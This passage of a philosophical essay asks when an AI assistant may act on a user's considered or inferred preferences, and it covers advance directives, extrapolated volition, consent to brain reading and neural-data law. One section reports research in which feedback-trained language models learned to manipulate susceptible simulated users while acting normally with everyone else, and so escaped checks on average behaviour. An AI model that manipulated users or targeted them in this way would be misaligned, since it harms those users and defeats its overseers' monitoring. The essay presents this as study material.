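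If she starts with the photographs, she is at +1, and the bill lowers that to +½, so she keeps the car. If she starts with the bill, she is at −1, and the photographs raise that to −½, so she sells it. She considers the same facts and discounts them by the same rule both times. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is familiar. Someone who starts with the photographs may see the bill as the price of keeping something precious, while someone who starts with the bill may look through the photographs to say goodbye.

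A defender of informed preferences could require Ana to go back over the facts until the order in which she considers them no longer matters. That would sometimes work, but if her first leaning has changed how she sees everything else, another round may only confirm it. It is probably better to accept a considered preference as settled only when every reasonable order of reflection leads to it. If different orders lead to different preferences, there is no fact yet about what Ana would want on reflection, and an assistant that reported one of them as hers would be making the choice for her.

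### Binding a later self

The third approach relies on something the person actually did. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas to be let go. Philosophers and doctors call it a "Ulysses contract" when someone tells others to disregard certain wishes she expects to have later. A woman with bipolar disorder might ask in writing, while she is well, that doctors admit her to hospital during her next manic episode even if she refuses.

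Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that request and help her order fast food.

One objection is that the later Alice has to live with the refusal and may have learned something since. Adults can normally withdraw an instruction, and an earlier instruction is not wiser because it came first. The reply is that a Ulysses contract does not depend on the earlier self being wiser in general. Ulysses foresaw a particular condition in which his judgement would fail, and the arrangement ended once the ship had passed the island. The woman with bipolar disorder can describe her condition just as precisely.

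This reply supports only some of these contracts. The closer the later state is to an ordinary change of mind, the weaker the case for ignoring it. Hunger does not take away Alice's capacity to decide what to eat, so a permanent ban on burgers enforced by software looks more like losing control than exercising it. She could instead ask the assistant to remind her of her reasons and wait ten minutes before ordering. That would protect her against an impulse while still letting her overrule her earlier decision.

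### Margo's directive

The conflict is much harder to resolve when the later self will never recover the capacity to decide. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She read mysteries, though her place in the book seemed to jump about at random, and she was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that years earlier, while competent, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure.

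Dworkin argues that respecting her autonomy means following the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo's pleasure in her days is an experiential interest, while her conviction that she should not end her life in dementia is a critical one. She had the capacity to form that conviction and has since lost the capacity to revise it. On his view, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions, so her earlier decision keeps its authority. He allows that doctors might have other reasons to treat her, such as compassion, but doing so would override her autonomy.

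Rebecca Dresser, a scholar of law and medical ethics, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people take life more or less as it comes instead of planning it as a coherent whole, and that it is unclear why a single document should govern the rest of such a person's life. People also often know little about dementia when they sign. Margo may have imagined constant distress, and unlike a competent patient, she can't change her instructions when she turns out to be content. Dresser also asks whether a patient so profoundly changed is still the person who signed the document, and therefore still bound by it. Above all, she objects that following the document would let Margo die of a curable illness while she is enjoying her life.

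Dworkin can answer some of this by requiring a better document. If Margo had visited a care home, met contented patients, and written that she refused treatment even if she became one of them, nobody could object that she hadn't foreseen it. The question about the woman in the room would remain. That question is also a problem for anyone who follows Frankfurt strictly. Margo may no longer have desires about her desires, and a theory that counted only those would give her present enjoyment no weight, which seems badly wrong.

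The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a middle position in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, and not merely enjoy them, even when they can't work out how to live by those values. She thinks carers should help these people do so. A brain scan that detected Margo's pleasure would not settle the dispute, since Dworkin never doubted that she was happy. On Jaworska's view, evidence that Margo still held convictions about her life would matter more.

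### Ana's mood and Ana's remark

Ana is competent, so she can revise anything she said. The assistant has little basis for treating her remark in spring as her considered preference and this morning's annoyance as noise.

On Frankfurt's view, it depends on whether Ana wants her annoyance to move her. She may have been glad of it, perhaps because she has felt for months that she keeps the car only out of guilt and the bill gave her the push she had been hoping for. On Watson's view, the assistant would need to know whether keeping the car expresses something she values or only her sense of what a good daughter does. The remark could come from either. Watson also points out that a strong desire can temporarily influence a person's judgement about what is worth doing. Grief could have influenced Ana's judgement in spring as easily as anger did today.

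If informed wishes are what count, Ana's annoyance deserves some weight because it came with news of the repair costs, which she didn't know in spring. An informed Ana would still consider the bill after her anger had passed. She would also consider that this buyer wants to break the car up, which neither the remark nor the annoyance reflects.

A commitment from Ana to keep the car would be the strongest reason to ignore her annoyance, but "I'll keep the car" is hardly a Ulysses contract. She did not ask anyone to hold her to it or mention a state in which she would stop being a reliable judge. She reported an intention, and people revise intentions when circumstances change. If she had told the assistant, "I get angry about money, so never let me sell Dad's car on the day a bill arrives", it would have had a clear instruction to wait until the next day.

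### A preference that does not exist yet

To avoid these questions, a system might scan Ana for her considered preference directly, but that preference exists only if she has already thought the matter through. Otherwise, the scan would find only memories and attachments that help determine what her preference would be. The system would then have to build a model of Ana and simulate her thinking the matter through to see what she would prefer.

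Its developers would have to choose the conditions of that reflection, including how long the modelled Ana thinks, which facts she considers and in what order, whether she talks to her sister, and whether she is still grieving. A more accurate scanner could improve the model of Ana as she is today, but the developers would still have to make those choices.

It would also be hard to check the result. *Against Utilitarianism*, a post about objections to theories of this kind, quotes the observation that their defenders usually think the ideal response makes something valuable, rather than revealing that it already is. If they are right, there is no independent answer to test the modelled Ana against. Her developers could check whether she reasons as the real Ana does under the same conditions, but not whether they had picked the right conditions.

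A simpler way to learn what Ana would want after reflection is to let her reflect. The assistant could give her the facts and some time, and she would then have an actual preference. She might form a rough one within an hour.

### Extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal that an AI should act on its model of what people would want on reflection is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It concerns a superintelligent machine acting for all of humanity, but it begins with an example about one person. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and thinks that giving him box A would not really help him.

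As Yudkowsky puts it, nobody has a display on the back of the neck showing their volition. Even an AI with a complete readout of Fred's brain would need a procedure for getting from Fred as he is to what he would want. Yudkowsky calls this procedure the "dynamic". A dynamic can be a bad one, such as a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

For humanity as a whole, the dynamic would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would also model how people would develop together, and act where their extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how far to trust the result:

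- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person today. Fred would accept box B at once. A distant wish might be incomprehensible to him.
- *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is. Ana's two orders of reflection, with their opposite results, would count as spread.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. A man who would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't, is muddled about bananas.

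When spread and muddle grow too large, Yudkowsky wants the young AI to leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. He also wants it to be much more certain before acting on an extrapolated yes than before heeding an extrapolated no. If people's distant future selves would be horrified by something, that is a good reason not to do it, but their inexplicable love of cheesecake would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with it now.

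His rule is stricter for people helping their friends. They should not extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because they are bad at it and too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands. Yudkowsky thinks other precautions apply to an enormously powerful machine, which could do terrible harm by granting a foolish wish. But an assistant that handles online sales is much more like a person helping a friend.

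*Coherent extrapolated dreaming* argues that the proposal has a central gap because nobody has a theory of what makes something capable of becoming wiser. A long process of simulated thinking might therefore end in wisdom or in elaborate nonsense. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, presents it as something to try only with a very advanced AI that its makers are extremely confident they can align with complicated goals, and Ana's assistant is far from meeting those conditions.

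### The search for purified preferences

Some economists have attempted something similar with ordinary data. They treat inconsistencies in people's choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what each person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) use several experiments to criticise this practice in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

In one of them, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted at least $7.12 to sell it, while others, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups would go home with either a mug or cash, so the difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low. An assistant would face the same difficulty if Ana refused to *sell* the car for a certain sum but chose the money when asked whether she would rather *have* the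 car or that sum.

In another experiment, closer to the case of Ana's mood, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Hunger today is a poor reason to want a chocolate bar next week, but this doesn't show that the workers who chose chocolate really wanted an apple, because a person who has just eaten may underestimate how welcome the chocolate will be.

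Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an inner rational agent with perfectly consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences. To test the idea, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He is otherwise like Joe, an ordinary man who is more likely to choose cream cake if it stands at the front of the cafeteria counter. They think it is a mistake to blame choices like Joe's on errors of reasoning, because SuperReasoner could know every fact about the cake and still want it more when it was in front of him.

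Some mistakes are easy to identify. If two energy suppliers sell exactly the same product and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, she has presumably made a mistake. We can judge this because almost everyone prefers to pay less for the same thing, but people share no comparable preference between a father's car and a sum of money.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It appeals instead to structural rationality, which roughly means that a person's attitudes fit together. This seems a fair reply to the charge of bad psychology, since a person can fall short of a standard without having a perfect reasoner inside her. It is less helpful in practice. Someone who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York has to change at least one of these preferences, but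 she can't work out which city to visit from consistency alone.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, whom Infante and colleagues also discuss, offer a more cautious method. They set aside choices people made while their attention or thinking was impaired, keep the preferences that hold across the remaining situations, and accept that some questions stay open. If Ana wanted to keep the car whether she was calm or angry, and whether she was asked to sell it or to choose, the assistant could be fairly confident of her preference. If her answer varied, it would learn that she was undecided.

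### Systems that change the preferences they serve

Displayed readings are only one way in which an assistant can alter what Ana wants, since it also decides which offers she sees and how it describes them. Carroll and colleagues study this problem mathematically. They represent a person's state of mind at a given time by θ, which covers everything that affects how she judges what the system does. Each θ has its own reward function R, which scores the system's actions. A system that tries to please her at every moment maximises, in simplified form,

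R_θ₀(first action) + R_θ₁(second action) + R_θ₂(third action) + …

The system's actions can change θ, which changes how everything afterwards is scored. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and at first he would score seeing one at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system does best by converting him, even though nobody programmed it to manipulate him.

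Following Bob's original judgement would protect him, but the same rule fails in other cases. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he was. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all and find a serious flaw in each.

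| What the system tries to satisfy | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person's judgement at each moment | It can pay to change her into someone easier to please |
| Her judgement at the end, looking back | Objections she had along the way count for nothing |
| Her judgement at the start | It can lock in early views, or make her unhappy by her later ones |
| The judgements she would have had without the system | It cannot help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
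| Her current judgement, as long as her preferences develop as they would have without the system | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her judgement of the next step only | It may offer clickbait, and it can't plan |
| One judgement that somebody has picked as the correct one | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still push her away from it |
| Only what every possible version of her rates at least as highly as inaction | Often nothing but inaction qualifies |

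Carroll and colleagues place extrapolated volition under the "correct judgement" rule. Their examples are small models with invented numbers, so they show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. Later work found the problem in trained language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving normally with everyone else. The simulated users were language models, so the experiment is poor evidence of how easily real people would be manipulated. It does show that a check on average behaviour could miss the manipulation.

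This matters when Ana reflects with the assistant's help. In the example with the photographs and the bill, an assistant trained to complete sales could sway her just by showing her the bill first. Everything it showed her would be true, and she would end up with an informed preference that she could explain and defend. Her satisfaction afterwards would not reveal the influence. To detect it, developers would need a randomised test, as with displayed readings, but one that varied the order of the facts between owners.

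### Whether a considered preference can replace consent

Even if the assistant solved all these problems and knew that Ana would want to accept the offer after careful reflection, there would be a good reason to wait for her to say so. Dworkin, who would follow an earlier document in deciding whether Margo lives, gave that reason in a different debate. Criticising the use of imaginary agreements in political philosophy, he argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. If he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned what it was worth, nobody may make him sell it at that price on Wednesday.

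His seller would have agreed out of ignorance, whereas Ana's hypothetical agreement would be informed, which makes it better evidence of what is good for her. But it doesn't weaken her claim to the car, because a person can have an excellent reason to give permission and still not give it. On Railton's theory, the informed Ana would at most want the real Ana to accept the offer, and the real Ana would still have to accept it.

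This claim is hardest to defend when a considered preference does seem to give permission. Ana might have told the assistant, "Sell my things whenever you're sure I'd agree if I thought it over." The assistant could then use an accurate model of her reflection to determine whether a particular sale was allowed. But the permission would come from her instruction, and her considered preference would set its limits. Likewise, whatever authority Margo's document has comes from her signing it while she was able to decide. If doctors had only worked out that she would have signed such a document, they would have a prediction like those discussed earlier for patients who cannot be asked.

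A considered preference cannot cancel consent either. If Ana accepts the offer while still annoyed, knowing the terms and under no pressure, she has consented, even if she would have refused when calmer. The assistant may still have good reason to check with her before acting, since her mood may not last.

Waiting would also decide the matter, because the offer lapses in an hour and Ana would then keep the car. An assistant that always waited for the calmer Ana would in effect be following its own guess about her considered preference. It can instead quote what she said in spring alongside the price, the repair bill and the buyer's plan to break the car up, and ask whether she still wants to keep it. Her answer may be hasty, but she is entitled to decide hastily about her own car.

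## Permission to read, and mental privacy

Until now the assistant has looked into Ana's state of mind whenever that seemed useful, and nobody has asked who gave it permission. Headbands that record brain activity during sleep are already on sale. Suppose Ana wears one to her meeting because it is supposed to help her concentrate, and the assistant can access its recordings. They might show whether she has decided to accept the offer for her father's car. But she never agreed to let the assistant look at them, and she may well mind.

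### The regress

If reading someone's mind without her permission wrongs her, the assistant needs Ana's permission before it reads her mind. If it read her mind to find out whether she permits this, that reading would need permission too, and so would any reading before it. The first reading would therefore always come before any permission the assistant could find in her mind.

The regress limits what the assistant can know, but it doesn't prove that the first reading must wrong Ana. On the mental-state view, she may already have silently decided that the assistant may look. But the assistant can't find that out without looking, so it takes a risk with her privacy that she may not have accepted. Renzo would presumably call her consent defective, because the assistant was not responding to any sign of it when it first looked. On the communication view, her silent decision would not be permission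 at all.

Renzo sets aside the question of permission to read minds by stipulating that people are connected to the device whether they want it or not. That is a fair way to isolate the effect of a detected decision. But a car's owner has separate claims against people taking her car and against people looking into her mind, and she can give up the first while keeping the second. If a man reads in her diary that she has decided to let him have the car, on Renzo's view he may be free to take it, even though he had no right to open the diary.

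Some reading needs no permission, such as noticing that a friend looks tired. Chandler (2025), in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, observes that people have always drawn such inferences, and that the law protects private spaces partly to give people a refuge from them. So the regress begins only where a reading goes beyond what people expect from those around them. Everyday signs such as a relaxed face can't settle whether Ana would allow more, because they don't express a decision about her brain recordings.

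A device could also wait for a deliberate signal, such as the unlocking keyword described earlier, before it decodes anything else. This solves much of the problem in practice, but the decoder has to process Ana's brain activity to detect the keyword, just as a smart speaker has to listen for its wake word. Ana would have to permit that initial processing in some other way.

### Agreeing beforehand

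Ana can prevent the regress by saying yes in words before the assistant reads anything, because her answer then doesn't depend on a reading. But she needs to know what she is agreeing to, and "you may read my mind" is far too vague.

The scope of a person's permission should determine which signals the assistant may use, what it may look for and what it may do with what it finds. Lavazza describes a person who lets a device decode her inner speech while it is switched on, but objects to continuous recording, long-term storage and the use of her data to train other systems. Her consent to the decoding does not waive her mental privacy in general.

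Duration is hard to settle because it includes how long anyone may keep the recordings. A better decoder may get more out of today's recording in five years, so agreeing to storage partly means agreeing to readings that nobody can describe yet. If Ana withdraws her permission, deleting the recording does not delete a line in her profile that describes her as sentimental about cars, so her permission should also cover what happens to conclusions the assistant has already drawn.

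Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) argue that ordinary consent falls short when an AI interprets brain signals. Someone who types can see at once whether the computer got it right, but the user of a brain-reading device often can't check how it interpreted her signals. The device may act within milliseconds, and it may use signals she doesn't know she is producing.

These are serious problems, but patients consent to operations even though they can't check a surgeon's stitches either. On Millum and Bromwich's modest standard, Ana wouldn't need to understand how a decoder works to validly consent to the assistant looking for signs of a decision about the car. That consent would not cover estimating her risk of depression.

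If the assistant secretly reads Ana's intentions and she later says that's fine, her consent doesn't justify what it did. Horiuchi argues this about covert methods in general. Ana can still forgive the reading and allow the assistant to use the result from then on.

### Standing authorisation

Asking permission before every reading would defeat the purpose. If an assistant had to interrupt Ana's meeting to ask whether it may read her, it could ask her about the car instead. A consent reader therefore makes sense only with a standing authorisation, which a person gives in advance for a class of actions or readings and can withdraw.

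Ferreira sketches how an assistant could work under such an arrangement. The user gives it a revocable mandate that limits both what it may perceive and what it may do. The assistant first discards every source of information the mandate doesn't allow, then estimates the user's condition from the rest. It can learn to interpret the allowed sources better, but it can't expand its permissions without explicit approval. That stops the regress, because the permission to look never depends on an inference. The framework is theoretical, and Ferreira reports no tests of it.

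Ana's authorisation might read: "While I'm at work, you may use my calendar and messages, but not the headband, to judge when I can answer a question about a sale. Delete your conclusions each evening. This permission lasts until the end of the year, or until I say stop." This would let the assistant choose a good moment to message her but not sell anything, since permission to read someone doesn't include permission to act on what the reading shows.

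Suppose Ana had allowed the headband too, and silently decides during the meeting that she no longer wants to be read. On the mental-state view, her permission ends at that moment. A working reader was allowed to look until then, so it might detect the change, and it should then stop. But it can't later check whether she has renewed her permission, because checking would be the reading she has just forbidden. She has to switch it back on with a word or a button. She also needs an off switch that works without the reader, which might miss her change of mind.

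Even if a person clearly withdraws permission, the device may keep running. Ferreira distinguishes revoking a mandate, which ends an assistant's authority, from shutting the assistant down, which ends its operation, and different parties can hold these two powers. If the manufacturer runs the headband's software, the recording could continue after Ana withdraws her permission. A device can also be taken away while its user's permission still stands. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe an Australian woman with epilepsy who came to experience her seizure-predicting implant as part of herself. She lost it after the company behind it collapsed, and she described its removal as "taking away a part of me".

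### People who cannot agree first

The regress is most serious for patients who can communicate only through their brain activity, such as those who answered questions by imagining tennis. They can't agree to the first scan, because they can answer only through a scan, so somebody else has to authorise it.

Horiuchi's conditions for surrogate permission are a useful guide here, although they concern systems that automatically intervene in a person's body, treatment, communication or choices. The surrogate needs legal authority, and the patient must be unable to make the choice herself. The intervention must have a limited purpose and be the least restrictive one available, and someone independent must review serious effects. In an emergency that leaves no time for permission, those who act must document what they do, confine it to the emergency and limit its duration. An independent authority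 with the power to stop them must review it promptly.

The limited purpose of a first scan would be to find out whether the patient can answer. If she can, the doctors should soon ask her whether she wants to go on, and from then on she can give permission herself. Chandler asks whether people ever have a right to have others infer their mental states. This patient has the best case for such a right, because complete mental privacy would leave her unable to communicate.

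None of this applies to Ana, who can answer for herself, and missing a good price for a car is not an emergency.

### Two kinds of mental privacy

A permission to read also has to fit the kind of privacy at stake. Ienca distinguishes mental privacy in the narrow sense, which concerns what a person is thinking, feeling, intending or remembering now, from mental privacy in the broad sense, which concerns statistical inferences about her traits, risks and dispositions. Reading from a recording that Ana has just decided to sell would affect her privacy in the narrow sense. If the same recording were used to infer that she has a raised risk of dementia, that would affect her privacy in the broad sense, even though it would reveal none of her thoughts.

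The two kinds of intrusion do different harm. Reading a thought as someone has it is objectionable largely regardless of how anyone uses it. Ienca quotes the philosopher Michael Lynch, who imagined somebody reading all your thoughts telepathically and concluded that "your existence as a distinct person would begin to shrink". A statistical profile does harm mainly because others can use it to sort people, set their prices or turn them away, as when an insurer charges Ana more without knowing what she is thinking.

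Ienca therefore suggests different rules for decoding thoughts and for statistical inference. Decoding should require informed consent for a particular purpose. Inference should follow rules closer to data-protection law: whoever collects the data should use it only for the original purpose, the inference should be necessary and proportionate, and someone independent should check. Consent works less well for inference because Ana can't easily foresee every conclusion that a pattern in her data might support.

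The distinction is about what someone learns, and the source of the data doesn't reliably determine that. An assistant that stored the draft Ana deleted in an earlier example would have captured a thought she decided not to share, without any brain recording. A brain scan can also reveal a disposition without revealing any thought.

*Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading* (Mecacci and Haselager, 2017) includes two criteria that help to compare the sources. They are whether a method can work without the person knowing and whether it can work against her will. Current brain decoders protect people fairly well on both counts, since most need visible equipment and hours of cooperative training. Messages and purchase records offer little protection, because an assistant can analyse years of Ana's in seconds without her noticing.

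A reading can also do harm when it is wrong. Chandler points out that brain data threaten mental privacy if they support conclusions about the mind, or if people make decisions believing that they do. If a brain pattern accompanies both anxiety and excitement, it is a guess to call Ana anxious from that pattern alone. A buyer who believed the guess might still lower his offer.

### Attempted speech and meaning

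Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, look for part of the answer in how the brain produces speech. The process has several stages, beginning in a widespread network that represents meaning and ending in the motor cortex, where some neurons are as few as two connections away from the muscles of the vocal tract. In a person who speaks English and Chinese, the first stage represents the concept "woman" in much the same way for both languages, but the last stage differs because the two words require different movements.

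Only the signals for movement are closely tied to an attempt to speak. A decoder trained on signals for meaning might also produce words while its user watched a film, listened to a friend or thought in private. Sankaran and Chiong conclude that an important feature of any decoded signal is its "communicative intent", the extent to which the person meant to communicate.

Sankaran and Chiong do not want to allow decoding from the motor cortex and ban the decoding of meaning. Some strokes and forms of ALS damage the motor cortex, and those patients may only ever be able to use a decoder of meaning. The motor cortex is also not a perfectly safe source, since Kunz and colleagues decoded imagined speech from it. And Sankaran and Chiong acknowledge that communicative intent is still a hazy notion. For example, someone who makes a slip of the tongue intended to speak but did not intend to say that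 word.

Communicative intent protects the user of a speech device because the device can ignore whatever she didn't mean to say. But a consent reader of the kind Renzo imagines is supposed to find decisions that the person has not expressed, so it would have to read the signals that a careful speech device ignores. Almost all the protection would therefore have to come from the permission to read and from limits on what happens afterwards.

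### What a yes-or-no device takes in

A consent reader would take in far more information than its lamp shows. If it has 100 electrodes and measures the signal at each one 50 times a second, it takes 18 million measurements in an hour to produce one yes or no. Its makers might reply that it would reveal very little, because a lamp that is either on or off gives the smallest possible amount of information, but that describes only the output.

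Those measurements contain much more than the answer. Ienca notes that recordings made to decode speech could also help to track a degenerative brain disease, a patient's response to medication or cognitive decline. The device's makers could learn any of this without decoding a sentence. To tell whether Ana has permitted this sale, the device must also distinguish her decision from a wish, a memory of last year's offers and a thought about her neighbour's car, so it may have to work out quite a lot about her other thoughts before it can disregard them.

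Even the one-word answers can reveal a lot if somebody can ask often enough. Suppose the lowest price Ana would accept is one of the 64 multiples of $100 from $100 to $6,400, and a buyer can vary his offer while watching a lamp that lights up exactly when she would accept. He would start at $3,200. If the lamp lit up, he would try a lower price, and otherwise a higher one. Each answer halves the possibilities, so he would know her minimum after six offers without her telling him anything. She would have lost any chance to bargain.

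What someone shows her also matters. Rainey and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers hid cues in a computer game and recorded how the players' brains responded. The recordings could reveal details about bank PINs and other private information without the players knowing. A permission that covers only the output ("it may tell the assistant yes or no") would leave all this out. It should also require that the device process recordings locally and then delete them, that it answer only questions about genuine offers, and that buyers never see the lamp.

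### Room to think

Rainey and colleagues compare a person whose brain is being observed with a diarist who learns that someone else can read her diary. The diarist can write less candidly, but the observed person would find it much harder to think less candidly, and trying to do so would distort her thinking. People often need to consider ideas they will reject. Someone may work through a cruel argument to find out what is wrong with it, and a brain recording would show the argument whether or not she believed it.

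A consent reader could interfere with the decision it is supposed to detect. To decide well, Ana may need to imagine the empty garage, feel relieved, feel guilty about the relief and then imagine it again. She might avoid doing this if a stray thought could set off a sale.

It is unclear how strong this effect would be. Lavazza reports that José Muñoz has called for research into whether regular users of neurotechnology learn to regulate their thoughts because of what a device might reveal. Ana might instead get used to the headband and forget about it, as people forget that their phones track where they go. She would then not feel inhibited, but she would also be less likely to remember to switch the device off when she wants to keep a thought private.

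A speech device that uses a language model to predict the next words could also finish a sentence its user had not decided to say, and listeners would take the words as hers. Rainey and colleagues want users to have "veto control", the ability to stop or retract what a device does in their name. Retraction is useful after a wrong sentence, but it does less for Ana if the buyer has already started taking the car apart.

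### Bystanders

Ana can give permission only for herself. Her messages include what her sister wrote, possibly in confidence. The experiments on inner speech showed that recordings from the motor cortex can also reflect words a person hears, so a good enough reader might pick up parts of what her colleagues say in the meeting. None of them agreed to that. The same problem arises when people give an app access to their email, and few ask their correspondents first, but the colleagues would not expect a headband to overhear them. The assistant could at least discard anything it can recognise as someone else's words.

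Lavazza is more concerned about people the device never records. Research that helps a patient speak produces methods and expertise that others may later adapt for surveillance. The patient can accept risks to her own privacy but can't consent on behalf of strangers. Lavazza adds that responsibility for those risks should fall on researchers, funders, regulators and the public, not on people trying to regain speech.

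Willing users can also put pressure on the unwilling. If most sellers let buyers see a reading that proves the seller is serious, a seller who refuses will look as if she has something to hide. Even though the others may all have consented freely, the last few sellers would have little choice. Lavazza raises the same doubt about consent when employers monitor workers' fatigue for safety, since workers who refuse could lose their jobs.

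### Fiduciary duties

Because users can't check what a brain-reading system does with their signals, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that it should owe them the duties that a doctor or lawyer owes to a client. The law calls such people fiduciaries. It imposes these duties on them because they hold power over someone who has to trust them. There are three:

- *Loyalty* means putting the user's interests ahead of profit and of third parties, and disclosing conflicts. If the assistant's maker earns a commission on every sale, Ana should know.
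- *Care* includes thorough testing and continued monitoring, and also active support for the user's ability to make informed decisions.
- *Confidentiality* means exposing as little brain data as possible and sharing it only under narrow conditions that the user has agreed to.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues want to build these duties into the software through a "guardian" model that supervises the system. In their example, a paralysed person reaches for a cup with a robotic arm, and the system detects brain activity that precedes her conscious intention to reach. The system may use that activity to make the arm more responsive once she intends to move, but it may not start the movement. The equivalent for Ana would be an assistant that noticed her leaning towards a sale and prepared the paperwork, but left the offer alone until she accepted it.

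The proposal fills a gap, since nobody can write a permission that covers every possible misuse, and a duty of loyalty applies even to misuses nobody foresaw. But it governs how someone uses access to a mind and doesn't explain why they may have that access. Doctors are fiduciaries and still need consent to operate. Telling a system to serve a person's best interests is also risky because its estimate of those interests may differ from the person's own, as the conflict between Ana's mood and her remark in spring showed. And a program can't pay damages, so the duties will have little force unless a company owes them too.

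### Laws that protect brain data

Lawmakers have so far focused on where the data come from. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 through Law 21.383. As Horiuchi explains, the amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and psychological integrity, and directs legislators to protect brain activity and information derived from it in particular. The amendment guides later laws but does not itself specify what a headband maker must disclose or test.

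California and Colorado have added neural data to the sensitive categories in their privacy laws. Both define it by measurements of the nervous system, and California expressly excludes information inferred from other sources. Colorado places neural data within a wider category of biological data that counts as sensitive only if somebody uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. Colorado's rule might therefore not cover a headband that worked out what Ana had decided but wasn't used to identify her.

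The MIND Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how to govern neural data, but a study would not by itself give Ana any new protection.

UNESCO's 2025 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* is broader but not binding. It applies the same ethical principles to neural and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states, and asks governments to consider treating both kinds as sensitive. It also addresses companies that make access to goods or services depend on such data.

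In the European Union, the AI Act defines an emotion-recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data (data about a person's body or behaviour). Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes. Ana is at work, but the ban seems to be aimed at employers, and it would be odd if it stopped her from using her own assistant at her desk. The ban mentions only emotions, so it is unclear whether it would cover a detector of decisions. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines exclude the analysis of written text from the ban. Outside workplaces and schools, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, but under a July 2026 amendment the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027.

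The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, covers personal data from any source. It has no special category for inferences about the mind, although it gives extra protection to some of what they may reveal, such as health or religion. It also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An AI's decision to sell someone's car based on a reading of their intentions could well be such a decision, but the rule has exceptions, including one for explicit consent.

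### Regulating the inference whatever its source

In August 2026, Horiuchi proposed a rule based on what is inferred about a person rather than on the type of data used. In the proposal's example, an employer receives a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable. It makes no difference to the applicant whether the score came from a headset or from old posts online, but a law on neural data would cover only the headset score. Horiuchi's rule would apply whenever technology produces or shapes a result that people treat as evidence of someone's mental state and can link to that person, even if the result is inaccurate.

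The rule would not cover ordinary personalisation based on what people have openly chosen. For example, an assistant could still sort offers by Ana's past purchases. A score of 0.77 for "wants to sell" would trigger the rule, even if the developers called it a "sales propensity". The table compares the main rules for the two sources the assistant might use.

| Rule | Legal status | Recordings from Ana's headband | The text of Ana's messages |
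|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Binding; guides later laws | Within the clause on brain activity | Outside that clause |
| California | Binding | Sensitive as neural data | Not neural data; other privacy rules may apply |
| Colorado | Binding | Perhaps not sensitive unless used for identification | Not neural data; other privacy rules may apply |
| UNESCO | Not binding | Covered if they allow inferences about her mind | Covered on the same terms |
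| EU AI Act | Binding | Probably covered if used to infer emotions or intentions | Outside the ban on emotion inference, according to the guidelines |
| GDPR | Binding | Personal data; extra protection depends on what they reveal | The same |
| Horiuchi | A proposal | Covered if used to infer her mental state | Covered on the same terms |

Horiuchi's rules vary in strictness with how people use the inference. Suppose Ana has agreed that the assistant may judge from her messages when to contact her, and it does so on her own device. The basic duties would apply. The makers would have to explain what the assistant infers and how unreliable that is, and let her delete the results and stop the inferences without losing other services. If it monitored her continuously, they would also need explicit and renewable permission and would have to test how it performs when people don't cooperate.

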